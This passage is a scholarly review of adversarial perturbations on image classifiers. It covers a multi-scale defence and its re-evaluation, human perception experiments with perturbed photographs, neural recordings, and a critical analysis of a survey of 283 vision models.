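The defence gives a network four versions of each image at once, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, each with random noise, small shifts and changes of colour and contrast. It also takes a separate prediction from many of the network's internal layers, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that after an attack on the final layer, the predictions from most earlier layers still match the original object. A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions. It adjusts the scores so that no layer or class can dominate, then uses the third-highest score for each class, so that a large error in one layer can't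 determine the answer.

The best versions kept about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and 48% on CIFAR-100, which would have been a record. Large perturbations were also easy to interpret. Attacks turned a pear into two apples by drawing an edge down the middle, and an elephant into a dinosaur by making it green and spiky. Attacks that started from a plain grey image also produced recognisable objects.

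Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, then tested the published code with attacks designed for it. The random changes to the input and CrossMax both made the loss change so erratically from point to point that a gradient attack kept getting stuck. They therefore made perturbations using a version of the model with a simple average in place of CrossMax, and applied them to the real model. They also averaged the gradient over many random draws. The table shows accuracy on 100 test images at an L-infinity limit of 8/255. From the third row on, each row adds to the attack in the row above.

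| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Perturbations made without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and draws, and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Most of the apparent robustness was gradient masking. The first version of this re-evaluation had a bug that allowed perturbations up to ten times the limit. Fort discovered the bug, and the figures above come from the corrected version. They apply only to the single models in the released code. Fort and Lakshminarayanan did not release the larger combinations behind the 72% figure, but these use the same components, so there is little reason to expect them to be much more robust.

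In the re-evaluation, some of the small perturbations that defeated the model were still readable, including one that turned a cat into a dog, while others weren't. Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier defence, ME-Net, also had readable gradients but only modest robustness. They conclude that readability is not a reliable sign of robustness.

### Readability that comes from the attack

Even attacks on a model with no defence can produce recognisable pictures. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, made detailed pictures of volcanoes and Cambridge streets with ordinary CLIP models, which are easy to fool with noise-like perturbations. They changed only how the attack builds the image. They added together layers of every size, from a single block of colour to the full 224 by 224 pixels, and adjusted all the layers at once instead of adjusting each pixel separately.

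The coarse layers favour broad shapes over scattered speckle. In a layer of 4 by 4 blocks, each block covers 3,136 pixels of the full image, and its gradient is roughly the sum of those pixels' gradients. If the pixels' gradients all agree, as they do when the same change suits the whole region, the sum is 3,136 times the gradient of one pixel. If their signs are random, as in speckle, it is typically only 56 times that gradient.

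The attack also shifts the image at random and adds noise at each step. When Fort and Whitaker adjusted the pixels directly, the result looked like the usual noise. Random shifts, added noise and several models brought out some structure, and the layers of different sizes made the picture coherent. The model was equally easy to fool in every case. An attack that looks like a real object is therefore evidence about the model only if the attacker used a plain method that gives noise on standard models. Tsipras and colleagues' comparison meets that condition because they attacked standard and robust models in the same way.

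### What implies what

Several different methods of making a model robust also make attacks on it more readable, which is good evidence that robustness tends to produce aligned gradients. The model must also remain accurate and rely on features that people can see. Researchers now use this tendency in practice. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses gradients from a robust classifier to steer an image generator, and *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses robust networks to find realistic changes to an image that would alter another classifier's answer.

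A model whose gradients look like real objects is not necessarily robust. The multi-scale defence is a counterexample in practice, and a simple one can also be constructed. Adding the same quantity to every class's raw score leaves the model's probabilities and answers unchanged, but if that quantity depends on the image, it changes the gradient of every score. Someone could therefore make the gradients look like the object without making the model any harder to fool. Training a model to have such gradients can still increase robustness, as Ganz and colleagues found, probably in part because it makes the network smoother.

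In nearly all of this work, the researchers judged whether an attack was readable by looking at the pictures themselves or by using another network. Most of the pictures also came from perturbations many times larger than the limits used to measure robustness. They show what a robust model responds to when large perturbations are allowed, but they don't show whether a viewer would recognize anything in the smallest successful perturbation.

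## Do adversarial perturbations affect what people see?

Given enough time, people nearly always name an attacked photograph correctly. The perturbation may still affect them slightly, but the object is usually too clear for a faint pattern to change their answer. Researchers have therefore looked for weaker effects, for example by flashing images very briefly or asking people to compare two altered versions of one photograph. In these tests, perturbations made with standard models shift people's choices by a few percentage points. Perturbations made with robust models can change what most people report seeing, but only if the perturbations are fairly large.

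### Brief glimpses

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) used photographs of cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. They attacked ten CNNs at once, because a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to transfer to a new one. They also gave the networks an extra layer that blurs the image towards its edges, as the eye does.

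Each of the 38 participants saw an image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns, and then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". Some images were unaltered. Others had a perturbation towards the opposite class, which could change brightness by up to 32 of 255 steps, enough to notice. For the control images, the researchers turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it, so that it kept its size and texture but no longer matched the picture. On two networks that were not used to make the images, the attacks succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time, while the upside-down versions changed fewer than 1.5% of the networks' answers.

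People made more mistakes with the adversarial images than with the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues later reanalysed the same data and put the difference at between 4 and 9 percentage points. Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 22 were less accurate with the adversarial images.

To test whether people made the extra mistakes only because the perturbation covered up useful parts of the animal, Elsayed and colleagues included trials in which both available answers were wrong. For example, a participant might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". The perturbation limit in these trials was slightly higher, at 40 steps. People chose the attacker's class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes, so the perturbation did more than degrade the image. The effect was statistically significant when people answered quickly but not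 when they answered slowly.

When people have more time, the effect on naming shrinks or disappears. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test with 50 people and no time limit, and the error rate was 13.5% for adversarial images and 8.9% for controls. They accept that some of this difference, and some of the original effect, may arise because the perturbation obscures important details.

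Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, tried to make human faces look like monkey faces and vice versa. One of their methods was an attack on 14 CNNs. Even at its largest size, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 28 steps, this attack had essentially no effect on people, who saw each image for 1.5 seconds, or on face-selective neurons in two monkeys.

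Yuan and colleagues also blended monkey faces part of the way towards similar human faces, changing the images by the same amount as the attack. A classifier that used the monkeys' neural activity labelled 69% of the blended faces as human. The visual system is therefore sensitive to some changes this small, but the attack on CNNs did not produce them.

### Guessing what a machine would answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can tell why a model gave a strange answer. In eight experiments with about 1,800 people in total, they told participants that a machine had labelled some pictures and asked them to guess its labels. Many of the pictures were abstract patterns that an algorithm had gradually changed until AlexNet classified each one with high confidence as a bagel, a pinwheel or some other object. The rest were coloured static,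 altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-generated objects with altered surfaces.

In every experiment, more than 80% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines classify even these images. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and calculated how often people agreed with the machine on average.

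| Pictures and options | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns, 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, asked "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static, eight pictures to match to a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
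| Altered digits, nine options | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Computer-generated objects, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

A large share of participants can score above chance even when they agree with the machine on few pictures. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, someone who guesses at random matches the machine on one picture on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, along with half of those who had exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that about 45% of participants guessing at random would count as agreeing under this rule. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched the machine on at least half the pictures.

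Average agreement in those experiments was still nearly five times the chance rate. Dujmović and colleagues attribute this to a few patterns that plainly depict the object, such as a chain-link fence, and to others that share a colour or shape with it. For 21 of the 48 patterns, agreement was no better than chance.

In one of their own experiments, 200 people chose among four labels for each of ten patterns. When the three wrong labels were random, people picked the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels also suited the pattern, the figure fell to 28.5%, barely above the chance rate of 25%. For example, the network called one glowing orange curve a volcano, and the competing labels were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement fell below chance when the researchers switched to patterns that the network gave the same labels but that people had rated least like the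 object.

The researchers picked competing labels that were tempting, so 28.5% is not a neutral estimate of how much people and networks agree. But the network assigned its label with more than 99% confidence when all 1,000 ImageNet classes were available, including the tempting ones. The features people noticed only narrowed the answer to a group of objects. The result was the same for pictures that at least nine out of ten networks labelled alike, so a picture can transfer well between networks without transferring to people.

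These experiments provide little evidence about how small perturbations of photographs affect what people see, because most of the pictures were not photographs and the participants were mostly guessing a machine's answer. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubted that people could see a gibbon in Goodfellow and colleagues' picture of a panda, which had been perturbed by a tiny amount at every pixel. They suggested that the limits of human eyesight might explain this, rather than a difference in how people and networks recognise objects.

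### Two versions of one photograph

Veerabadran and colleagues tested perturbations of the size that attackers normally use, with limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16 brightness steps. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a cat, for instance. Both versions showed the same object, so the object could not decide the answer. The researchers attacked six networks together and made sure that the perturbations still worked when the image was rotated, resized or shifted. About 390 people took part online in each of three experiments, which differed in how the two versions were made:

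- In Experiment 2, the photograph already showed a cat. One perturbation made the networks more confident that it was a cat, and the other made them less confident. People might prefer the "more cat-like" version simply because it looks sharper.
- In Experiment 3, the photograph showed something else. One version had a perturbation towards "cat", and the other had the same perturbation reversed left to right. The two perturbations are equally large, but one may distort the picture more. A further test found that the unreversed version did look more distorted, but that this did not explain people's choices.
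- In Experiment 4, one version had a perturbation towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants had to pick the more cat-like version in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like version in others.

Experiment 4 has the best control. People's choices depended on the question, whereas if they were just choosing the sharper or less distorted version, they would have chosen it whatever the question. But the question sounds absurd when, for example, both pictures show an omelette, and people may interpret it in different ways.

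In all three experiments, people were more likely than chance to choose the version that the networks favoured. The difference from chance averaged about 4 to 6 percentage points across the four perturbation sizes, and it was greater for larger perturbations. In Experiment 4, with a limit of only 2 steps, people chose the favoured version on 52% of trials. A separate network, not used to make the perturbations, chose it on 85.3%.

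A result of 52% is small but unlikely to be due to luck. If the trials were divided equally among the four sizes, participants made about 9,300 choices at the smallest one, and pure guessing would usually give a figure within one point of 50%. The influence is still weak. If the perturbation decided some choices and people guessed the rest, it would need to decide only 4% of choices to produce a rate of 52%, because guessing would supply the other 48 points. To produce the network's 85.3%, it would have to decide about 71%.

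The networks also partly predicted which images would affect people most. Across the three experiments, the image-by-image correlation between people's preference and a separate network's preference ranged from 0.13 to 0.29. But when participants had to classify a single attacked image, they made relatively few mistakes, even at 16 steps.

### CNNs and vision transformers

Veerabadran and colleagues also asked whether the kind of network matters. They made one set of perturbations with CNNs and another with vision transformers, which rely on self-attention. Both kinds had learned from the same 300 million images before further training on ImageNet, where the CNNs reached 86.3% accuracy and the transformers 86.6%.

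They first repeated Experiment 4 with each set separately. People chose the predicted version 51.5% of the time with the CNN perturbations and 52.5% with the transformer ones. Both figures are reliably above 50%, but the difference between them could be due to chance (p = 0.062).

In Experiment 5, nearly 400 people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, one with a 16-step CNN perturbation and the other with a 16-step transformer perturbation. Both perturbations targeted the same class, and people chose which version looked more like that class. They preferred the transformer version by a margin of about 10 to 13 percentage points.

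This may be because transformers rely more on shape. On pictures whose shape suggested one object and whose texture suggested another, the transformers classified by shape 46.9% of the time and the CNNs 41.7%. The transformer perturbations also contained more edges, often along the outlines of objects in the photograph. People tended to prefer the version whose perturbation had stronger edges, though the correlation was only 0.16.

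Experiment 5 lacks the control that makes Experiment 4 convincing. Participants might have chosen the transformer version because its changes had more visible structure, regardless of the target class. Differences in brightness and contrast do not explain the preference, but asking about an unrelated class would have been a better check. The separate tests included that check and found no clear difference. The evidence is therefore good that people see the transformer perturbations as more like the target when the two are side by side, but much weaker that these perturbations have more influence on their own.

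### Perturbations from robust models

The largest effects come from Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They showed 119 online participants one image at a time for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. No pattern followed the image to interrupt processing, and participants could take as long as they liked to answer. The researchers corrected the results for careless clicks, which they estimated from trials showing a plain circle or triangle.

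The perturbations came from a standard ResNet-50, a common CNN, and three versions of it adversarially trained with L2 limits of 1, 3 and 10. Gaziv and colleagues concentrated on perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 30. On a 224-by-224 image, a norm of 30 is equivalent to changing every value by about 20 of the 255 brightness steps. Random changes of this size barely affect recognition. Two ordinary ImageNet photographs are typically separated by an L2 distance of about 130.

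In untargeted attacks with a norm of 30, perturbations from the standard model had almost no effect on people. Perturbations from the model trained with a limit of 3 led people to choose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. This result alone does not show that people saw something else, because a person who could not recognise the image and guessed among the nine options would also be wrong 89% of the time.

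The targeted attacks provide that evidence. When the attacker chose one of the other eight categories in advance, people reported it 60% of the time, against about 11% by guessing. If everyone who didn't recognise the chosen animal picked evenly among the nine options, about 55% of reports would have to come from recognition. Perturbations from the standard model had no targeted effect, and neither did blending in part of a real photograph of the chosen animal up to the same norm. The result therefore depends on using a robust model to choose which pixels to change.

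The method also worked on other starting images. People reported the chosen category 55% of the time when the researchers started from miscellaneous pictures found online, and 70% of the time when they started from pure noise. The researchers could also steer an image towards two animals at once, so that people's answers were split between the two.

People were still less sensitive than the models. Because researchers can't calculate a gradient through a human brain, Gaziv and colleagues compared people with a second robust model, trained in the same way from a different random start. People typically needed a perturbation about twice as large to be disrupted as much as this model.

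Training with a larger limit did not close the gap. Perturbations from the model trained with a limit of 10 disrupted people's reports less at each size than those from the model trained with a limit of 3. Perturbations from the model trained with a limit of 1 were also less disruptive. Some robust training therefore makes the perturbations affect people, but raising the limit does not keep increasing the effect. Reznik and colleagues also found that robust models predict human answers imperfectly when tested on images designed to make the models disagree.

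The short viewing time does not explain the results, because disruption was much the same in follow-up tests with viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds. Attacks on robust models tend to add parts of objects to an image, and people evidently recognise these parts even when a random change of the same total size would be too small to matter.

### Responses in the brain

Neurons respond to much smaller perturbations than these. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a brain area that helps recognise objects. Every day for six days, they fitted a robust network to the recordings, attacked the network, and showed the monkey the resulting images. The sites responded to perturbations with an L2 norm of only 1, less than the norm of changing a single pixel from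 black to white.

The sites were about ten times less sensitive than the corresponding units in a standard ResNet-50 but slightly more sensitive than those in robust networks. Their true sensitivity may be higher, since the researchers could attack only an approximate model of the neurons. A perturbation with a norm of about 2.5 could make a site respond as strongly to an image from the category it normally responded to least as to images from the category it responded to most.

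A large change in the activity of a few neurons may not change what an animal sees. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, used a robust network to alter photographs so that they raised activity at chosen neural sites in three monkeys and left neighbouring sites mostly unaffected. In some cases, the average increase was larger than a site's whole normal range, yet the altered photographs looked almost the same as the originals to the researchers. The researchers suggest that many patterns of activity may correspond to a similar percept, but they did not test perception or behaviour.

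Evidence from human brains is more limited. Veerabadran and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Representation of White- and Black-Box Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), that used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity through changes in blood flow. According to their summary, the study reports that the early visual cortex responds differently to adversarial perturbations than to random noise. The brain must register some such difference before a perturbation can influence a person's choices, but a difference in early visual areas does not mean that the perturbation will influence those choices.

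In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) attacked computer models of the human brain. Using existing fMRI recordings of four people who had looked at 1,000 photographs, they fitted a range of networks to predict the responses of brain areas that react most to faces, bodies or scenes. The fitted models predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. But in models built on standard networks, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 5, which pilot tests suggested people could not detect, could push the predicted response far outside its normal range. Perturbations of this size usually had little effect on the other models.

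Attacks on models built on robust networks needed larger perturbations, but these transferred better and changed the picture in ways that made visual sense, while attacks on the standard models produced only noise. To raise the predicted response of the face area, the attack on the robust models made parts of the picture look more like faces. To raise that of the scene area, it turned people into parts of the background.

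McNeal and Ratan Murty did not show the perturbed images to anyone in a scanner, so their results are predictions about the brain, which they say new experiments must test. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) included new scans. The researchers generated whole images to activate particular brain areas and found that the images reliably did so when people viewed them. This supports the general approach, but a whole generated image can differ from a photograph far more than a slightly perturbed photograph can.

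### A biased choice and a changed percept

A perturbation can shift people's choices without changing what they take the object to be. A simple model of Experiment 4 shows how. Suppose that each version of a photograph gives the viewer an impression of how cat-like it is, and that this impression varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1. The viewer picks the version that gives the stronger impression. If the two versions differ by d on average, the viewer picks the more cat-like one with probability

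Φ(d/√2)

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations on the normal curve into a probability. A rate of 52% corresponds to a d of about 0.07.

Now suppose that the viewer has to name a single picture of an omelette, and that the impression of an omelette is on average 3 units stronger than the impression of a cat, with the same variation in each. The viewer will mistakenly say "cat" about 1.7% of the time. A perturbation that adds 0.07 units to the impression of a cat raises this to only 1.9%. An experimenter would need tens of thousands of trials to detect this change, but far fewer to detect the same influence by having viewers compare pairs. Flashing an image briefly also makes the influence easier to detect, because it weakens the impression of the real object.

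The model does not specify what the viewer experiences. Someone might see a trace of a cat, or might see nothing unusual and make a slightly biased guess. Zhou and Firestone point out that people distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be it, as when a cloud looks like a dog. Most classifiers cannot express this distinction because they have to choose a label, and a participant with two buttons cannot express it either. A "Cannot tell" button, like the one in Borji's experiment, at least separates recognition from lucky guesses.

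For large perturbations from robust models, the more natural explanation is that they change what people see. People saw one image, answered a question about what it showed, and chose the attacker's category far more often than chance. They had no second version to compare it with and no reason to search for a faint resemblance to that category.

But if people see a frog in a picture that began as a dog, it is debatable whether the attack has fooled them or turned the picture into one of a frog. Elsayed and colleagues raised this problem about their own images, which they flashed briefly. They argued that the images had fooled people, because people with unlimited time would generally still give the original answer. The same argument can't be made for the robust perturbations until someone shows that people return to the original category when they look for longer. If people still see a frog,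 a model that answers "frog" is giving the same answer they would.

Even a small bias might matter if it affected many people. Veerabadran and colleagues raise the possibility of altering a politician's photograph to make the person seem more trustworthy. Their experiments measured only how much a picture looked like an object such as a cat or a bottle, so whether perturbations can affect judgements of character remains untested.

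### Why the results differ

Differences in perturbations and tasks explain why the main experiments on human judgement look inconsistent. In the table, "up to" gives the maximum change to any pixel value, and "about" gives the equivalent if every value changed by the same amount.

| Experiment | Attacked model | Size, in brightness steps | Task and viewing time | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
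| Elsayed and colleagues | Ten CNNs | Up to 32 | Choose between two classes, 63–71 ms | 4 to 9 points more errors than with controls |
| Yuan and colleagues | 14 CNNs | About 28 | Human or monkey face, 1.5 s | Essentially none |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, Experiment 4 | Six networks | Up to 2 | Compare two versions, no time limit | Predicted version chosen 52% of the time |
| Gaziv and colleagues | One standard CNN | About 20 | Choose among nine categories, 200 ms | Almost none |
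| Gaziv and colleagues | One robust CNN | About 20 | Choose among nine categories, 200 ms | 90% moved off the original category, 60% onto a chosen one |

Comparing the standard and robust CNNs gives the clearest evidence that the source model matters, because the task, size and starting photographs were the same for both. Making a standard model's perturbation larger adds little that people can recognise.

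Perturbations may be more likely to affect people if they are made by attacking several standard models together. A perturbation that has to fool ten networks cannot depend on the quirks of one, and is more likely to contain something people also respond to. Elsayed and colleagues illustrate this with a cat perturbed towards "dog", which looks less like a dog as they reduce the number of networks, although they did not test this on participants. The number of networks could explain why perturbations made with groups of standard networks biased people's choices, while those made with the single standard CNN had no measurable effect. But the attack on 14 CNNs also had no measurable effect, so using many networks is not enough when people can see a face clearly and only have to name its species.

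The task accounts for much of the remaining difference. At 16 steps, the same kind of perturbation biased people's comparisons between two versions of an image but rarely made anyone misname a single image. The 52% and 60% figures therefore cannot be compared directly. One comes from people comparing two nearly identical pictures, where chance is 50%, and the other from people naming a single picture, where chance is 11%.

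Even when the model is robust, the effect on people depends on the size of the perturbation. For the model trained with a limit of 3, people's reports of the chosen category did not pass 10% until the perturbation reached an L2 norm of about 9, equivalent to changing every value by about 6 steps. All these experiments also let the attack use its full size limit, whereas attacks that seek the smallest perturbation can fool standard networks with an average change of less than two steps. In Experiment 4, perturbations of about that size shifted people's choices by only two points, even though the attack used six networks and the task was designed to reveal very weak effects.

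## Do more accurate models suffer attacks less related to what people use?

In the largest comparison so far, attacks on more accurate image classifiers needed larger perturbations, but those perturbations fell further from the features that people use. "More accurate" here means better at labelling ordinary ImageNet photographs, not more resistant to attack. The evidence that perturbations fall further from these features as accuracy rises is fairly good, but it covers only their location. The evidence that they get larger is weaker, and nobody has shown that greater accuracy causes either trend.

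### The survey of 283 models

Linsley and colleagues took most of their models from TIMM, a public library of trained networks that covers about a decade of computer vision. They count 127 CNNs, 123 vision transformers and 15 hybrids. The other 18 are evidently 14 models they trained on ClickMe maps and four CNNs they trained adversarially. They attacked each model on 1,000 photographs, one from each ImageNet class, using untargeted L2 PGD with three steps and a binary search for the smallest perturbation that worked.

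Attacks on more accurate models tended to need larger perturbations and to focus less on the parts of an image that people marked as important. Across the models, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.70 with perturbation tolerance and −0.53 with adversarial alignment, which measures whether an attack changes those parts.

The most accurate model was a version of EVA, a very large vision transformer. It classified 89.57% of ImageNet images correctly, and its alignment score was −0.15, so attacks on it mainly changed parts that people considered unimportant. MixNet-L, a much smaller CNN, had an accuracy of 78.98% and an alignment score of 0.38. The overall trend is weaker than the contrast between these two models, because a rank correlation of −0.53 means that accuracy accounts for only about 28% of the variation in the models' alignment ranks.

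Vision transformers tolerated larger perturbations on average than CNNs, but attacks on CNNs aligned better with the features people marked.

Linsley and colleagues express high statistical confidence in all these differences, but many of the models they surveyed are versions of the same design, including 28 of one transformer, XCiT, and 22 of one CNN, RegNet. Such versions are likely to behave alike, so the 283 models provide less evidence than 283 unrelated models would.

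### The reported trade-off

Linsley and colleagues plotted tolerance against alignment and found that most models did well on only one of the two. Some withstood fairly large perturbations, but successful attacks on them were poorly aligned with what people use. Others were easy to fool, but the attacks on them were moderately well aligned. They describe this pattern from the plot and give no correlation between the two measures.

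The adversarially trained CNNs were a partial exception. They tolerated large perturbations and had moderate alignment, but they were much less accurate on clean images. The EVA model roughly matched their tolerance and was about 22 percentage points more accurate. Attacks on the adversarially trained models still changed the surroundings at least as much as the object. Only the models trained on ClickMe maps clearly combined high tolerance with high alignment.

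Linsley and colleagues also point to a "Pareto front" in the plot, the set of models that no other model beats on both measures. This front is weak evidence of a trade-off because it would slope downwards even if the two measures were unrelated. Any model that was worse than another on both measures would not be on it. Random scores for 283 models would produce a front of the same general shape, but they would not produce the correlations with accuracy, which are therefore better evidence.

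The correlation across all the models may partly reflect a difference between CNNs and transformers. Suppose every CNN had an alignment score of 0.3, every transformer had a score of 0.1, and the transformers were usually more accurate. Accuracy and alignment would then be negatively correlated overall, even though they were unrelated within each family. Linsley and colleagues do not report separate correlations for the two families, so it is unclear how much of the −0.53 comes from the difference between them.

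They also attribute the trends to scale, meaning larger networks and more training data, but the correlations are with accuracy, which can rise for other reasons, such as a better training method. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of comparisons between models and people, which often mix differences in training objective, architecture, size and data.

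To isolate the effect of the training objective, Chang Ortega and colleagues trained the same architecture 11 times on the same data, varying the balance between labelling images correctly and learning which images are probable. The models' feature importance maps agreed best with ClickMe maps when training combined both goals. The researchers did not test attacks, but their result shows that agreement with people can change while architecture, size and data stay the same.

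### How far to trust the perturbation sizes

In their survey, Linsley and colleagues give an upper limit of 10 for the search, but report average tolerances of 23.95 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and 14.69 for one trained on ClickMe maps. An average cannot exceed the largest size allowed, so either the stated range is wrong or the figures are in different units.

How large an L2 norm of 23.95 is on a 224-by-224 image depends on the units. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it equals changing every value by about 16 of the 255 brightness steps, which is easy to see. If they run from 0 to 255, it equals changing every value by about a sixteenth of one step, which an ordinary image file cannot store. The 0-to-1 scale fits better with the remark that some of the perturbations were visible.

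The figures may instead describe the images after preprocessing. Networks usually rescale pixel values before using them, and Linsley and colleagues applied each model's own preprocessing before the attack. If one model divides the values by 0.25 and another by 0.5, the same change to a photograph counts as twice as large for the first model as for the second. The unit of measurement could affect a rank correlation only if it differed between models.

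Differences in image size cause a similar problem. Some of EVA's apparent tolerance may come from its larger, 336-pixel input, and Linsley and colleagues do not report correcting for this.

The search procedure may also favour accurate models directly. As published, it counts an attack as successful whenever the model's answer differs from the correct label. If the model already misclassifies the clean photograph, every perturbation counts as a success, and the search shrinks the perturbation towards its lower limit of 0.001. If two models both needed a perturbation of size 5 for every photograph they classified correctly, the one with 90% accuracy would average about 4.5 and the one with 70% accuracy about 3.5. The paper does not mention excluding photographs that a model misclassified before the attack.

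A few photographs that are very hard to attack can also raise the mean attack size. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of gradient-based attacks, notes that some researchers report the median instead, the size at which half the attacks succeed. The survey reports only the mean.

Another problem is that a three-step attack is weak. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) compared the perturbations that attacks found with the smallest possible ones, which were computable because the networks were small. Perturbations from the many-step Carlini–Wagner attack were on average within 11.6% of the minimum L-infinity norm, while single-step attacks did much worse. Even a many-step attack can miss the smallest perturbation by stopping at one that no small adjustment improves.

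There is no comparable figure for a three-step attack on a large transformer. If the gradients of more accurate models are harder for an attack to follow, a weak attack would exaggerate those models' tolerance the most, which could explain part of the trend.

The trend may still be real. Veerabadran and colleagues cite two other studies in which both CNNs and transformers became more robust to several kinds of attack as their training sets grew. The survey is less reliable for judging how much tolerance has increased, or which of two models is more tolerant.

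### Checks with other attacks

Linsley and colleagues repeated the tolerance measurements with L-infinity PGD and report a correlation of 0.72. They describe it in the main text as the correlation between accuracy and tolerance to L-infinity attacks, but in the appendix as the correlation between tolerance to L2 attacks and tolerance to L-infinity attacks. The first would replicate the trend, while the second would show only that models with higher tolerance to one attack tend to have higher tolerance to the other. An accompanying plot does show L-infinity tolerance rising with accuracy. They did not run a similar check for alignment.

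Linsley and colleagues also ran the slower Carlini–Wagner attack on 50 CNNs and 50 transformers, using 100 photographs. The rank correlation between its results and those from PGD was 0.71 for tolerance and 0.87 for alignment. These correlations measure how similarly the two attacks rank the models, not how either attack's results relate to accuracy.

The distinction matters because correlations do not simply carry over. If A and B have a correlation of r₁, and B and C have a correlation of r₂, the correlation between A and C can be anywhere in the range

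r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

If the survey's main correlations also hold among these 100 models, PGD tolerance has a correlation of 0.70 with accuracy and 0.71 with Carlini–Wagner tolerance, so the correlation between accuracy and Carlini–Wagner tolerance could be anything from about 0 to about 1. PGD alignment has a correlation of −0.53 with accuracy and 0.87 with Carlini–Wagner alignment, so the correlation between accuracy and Carlini–Wagner alignment could be anything from −0.88 to −0.04.

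The extremes are unlikely, but the calculation shows that the check supports the fall in alignment more strongly than the rise in tolerance. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, alignment would still fall as accuracy rises, though the relationship might be very weak, and tolerance might not rise. Correlating accuracy directly with the Carlini–Wagner results would show whether both findings hold, but Linsley and colleagues do not report this.

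### Whether the alignment scores are fair to transformers

An attack can concentrate on an animal's face and still get a low alignment score if the perturbation is grainy. ClickMe maps vary smoothly because players painted whole patches, whereas a perturbation may change one pixel a lot and its neighbour hardly at all. The score ranks each pixel separately, so the barely changed neighbour counts as a disagreement even though it is also on the face.

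Grainy gradients occur in CNNs as well as in transformers, where the borders between patches could leave a grid in the gradient. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) found similar fine-grained artefacts in the gradients of a ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt (a more recent CNN) and a vision transformer.

In the CNNs, Muzellec and colleagues traced much of the problem to max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block. The gradient flows back only to the position that held that value, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. Replacing max-pooling with averaging greatly reduced the pattern. In all three networks, the gradient still predicted small changes in the model's output almost as well after they removed much of its fine detail.

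These results give no reason to think that graininess lowers only transformers' scores. Fine noise spread evenly over an image would also pull a score towards zero but not below it. Such noise might explain why one model scores 0.1 and another 0.3, but it would not explain EVA's score of −0.15.

Fel and colleagues also found evidence against this explanation. They compared the gradients of 84 networks with ClickMe maps, and the most accurate networks did not agree best with people. This held when they shrank the maps by a factor of 4 or 16. Shrinking a 224-pixel map by a factor of 16 leaves a grid of 14 by 14 cells, each about the size of a transformer's patch, so most artefacts within a patch should average out. Linsley and colleagues do not report the same test for perturbations. They could run it by blurring the map of how much each pixel changed before ranking the pixels.

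A bias towards the centre of the image could matter more. The filters in a CNN cover pixels near the border fewer times than those in the middle, so its gradient may be weaker near the border whatever the image shows. Since the objects are usually near the centre too, this alone could raise a CNN's alignment score. Transformers usually don't have this uneven coverage, because each pixel belongs to exactly one patch. The survey doesn't control for position, so it is unclear how much of the difference between the families comes from this bias.

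The choice of map also affects how human-like a transformer appears. Fel and colleagues traced a vision transformer's attention from layer to layer back to the image patches and found a correlation of 0.39 with ClickMe maps. The same network's gradient reached only 28.7% of the agreement between two groups of people, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.19. An attack follows the gradient, so the lower figure is more relevant to robustness. A transformer may draw information from the parts of an image that people consider important and still be easiest to fool by changing other parts.

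Linsley and colleagues suggest that people would dismiss attacks on large transformers as harmless image distortion. This is plausible, but the researchers did not show the attacked photographs to anyone.

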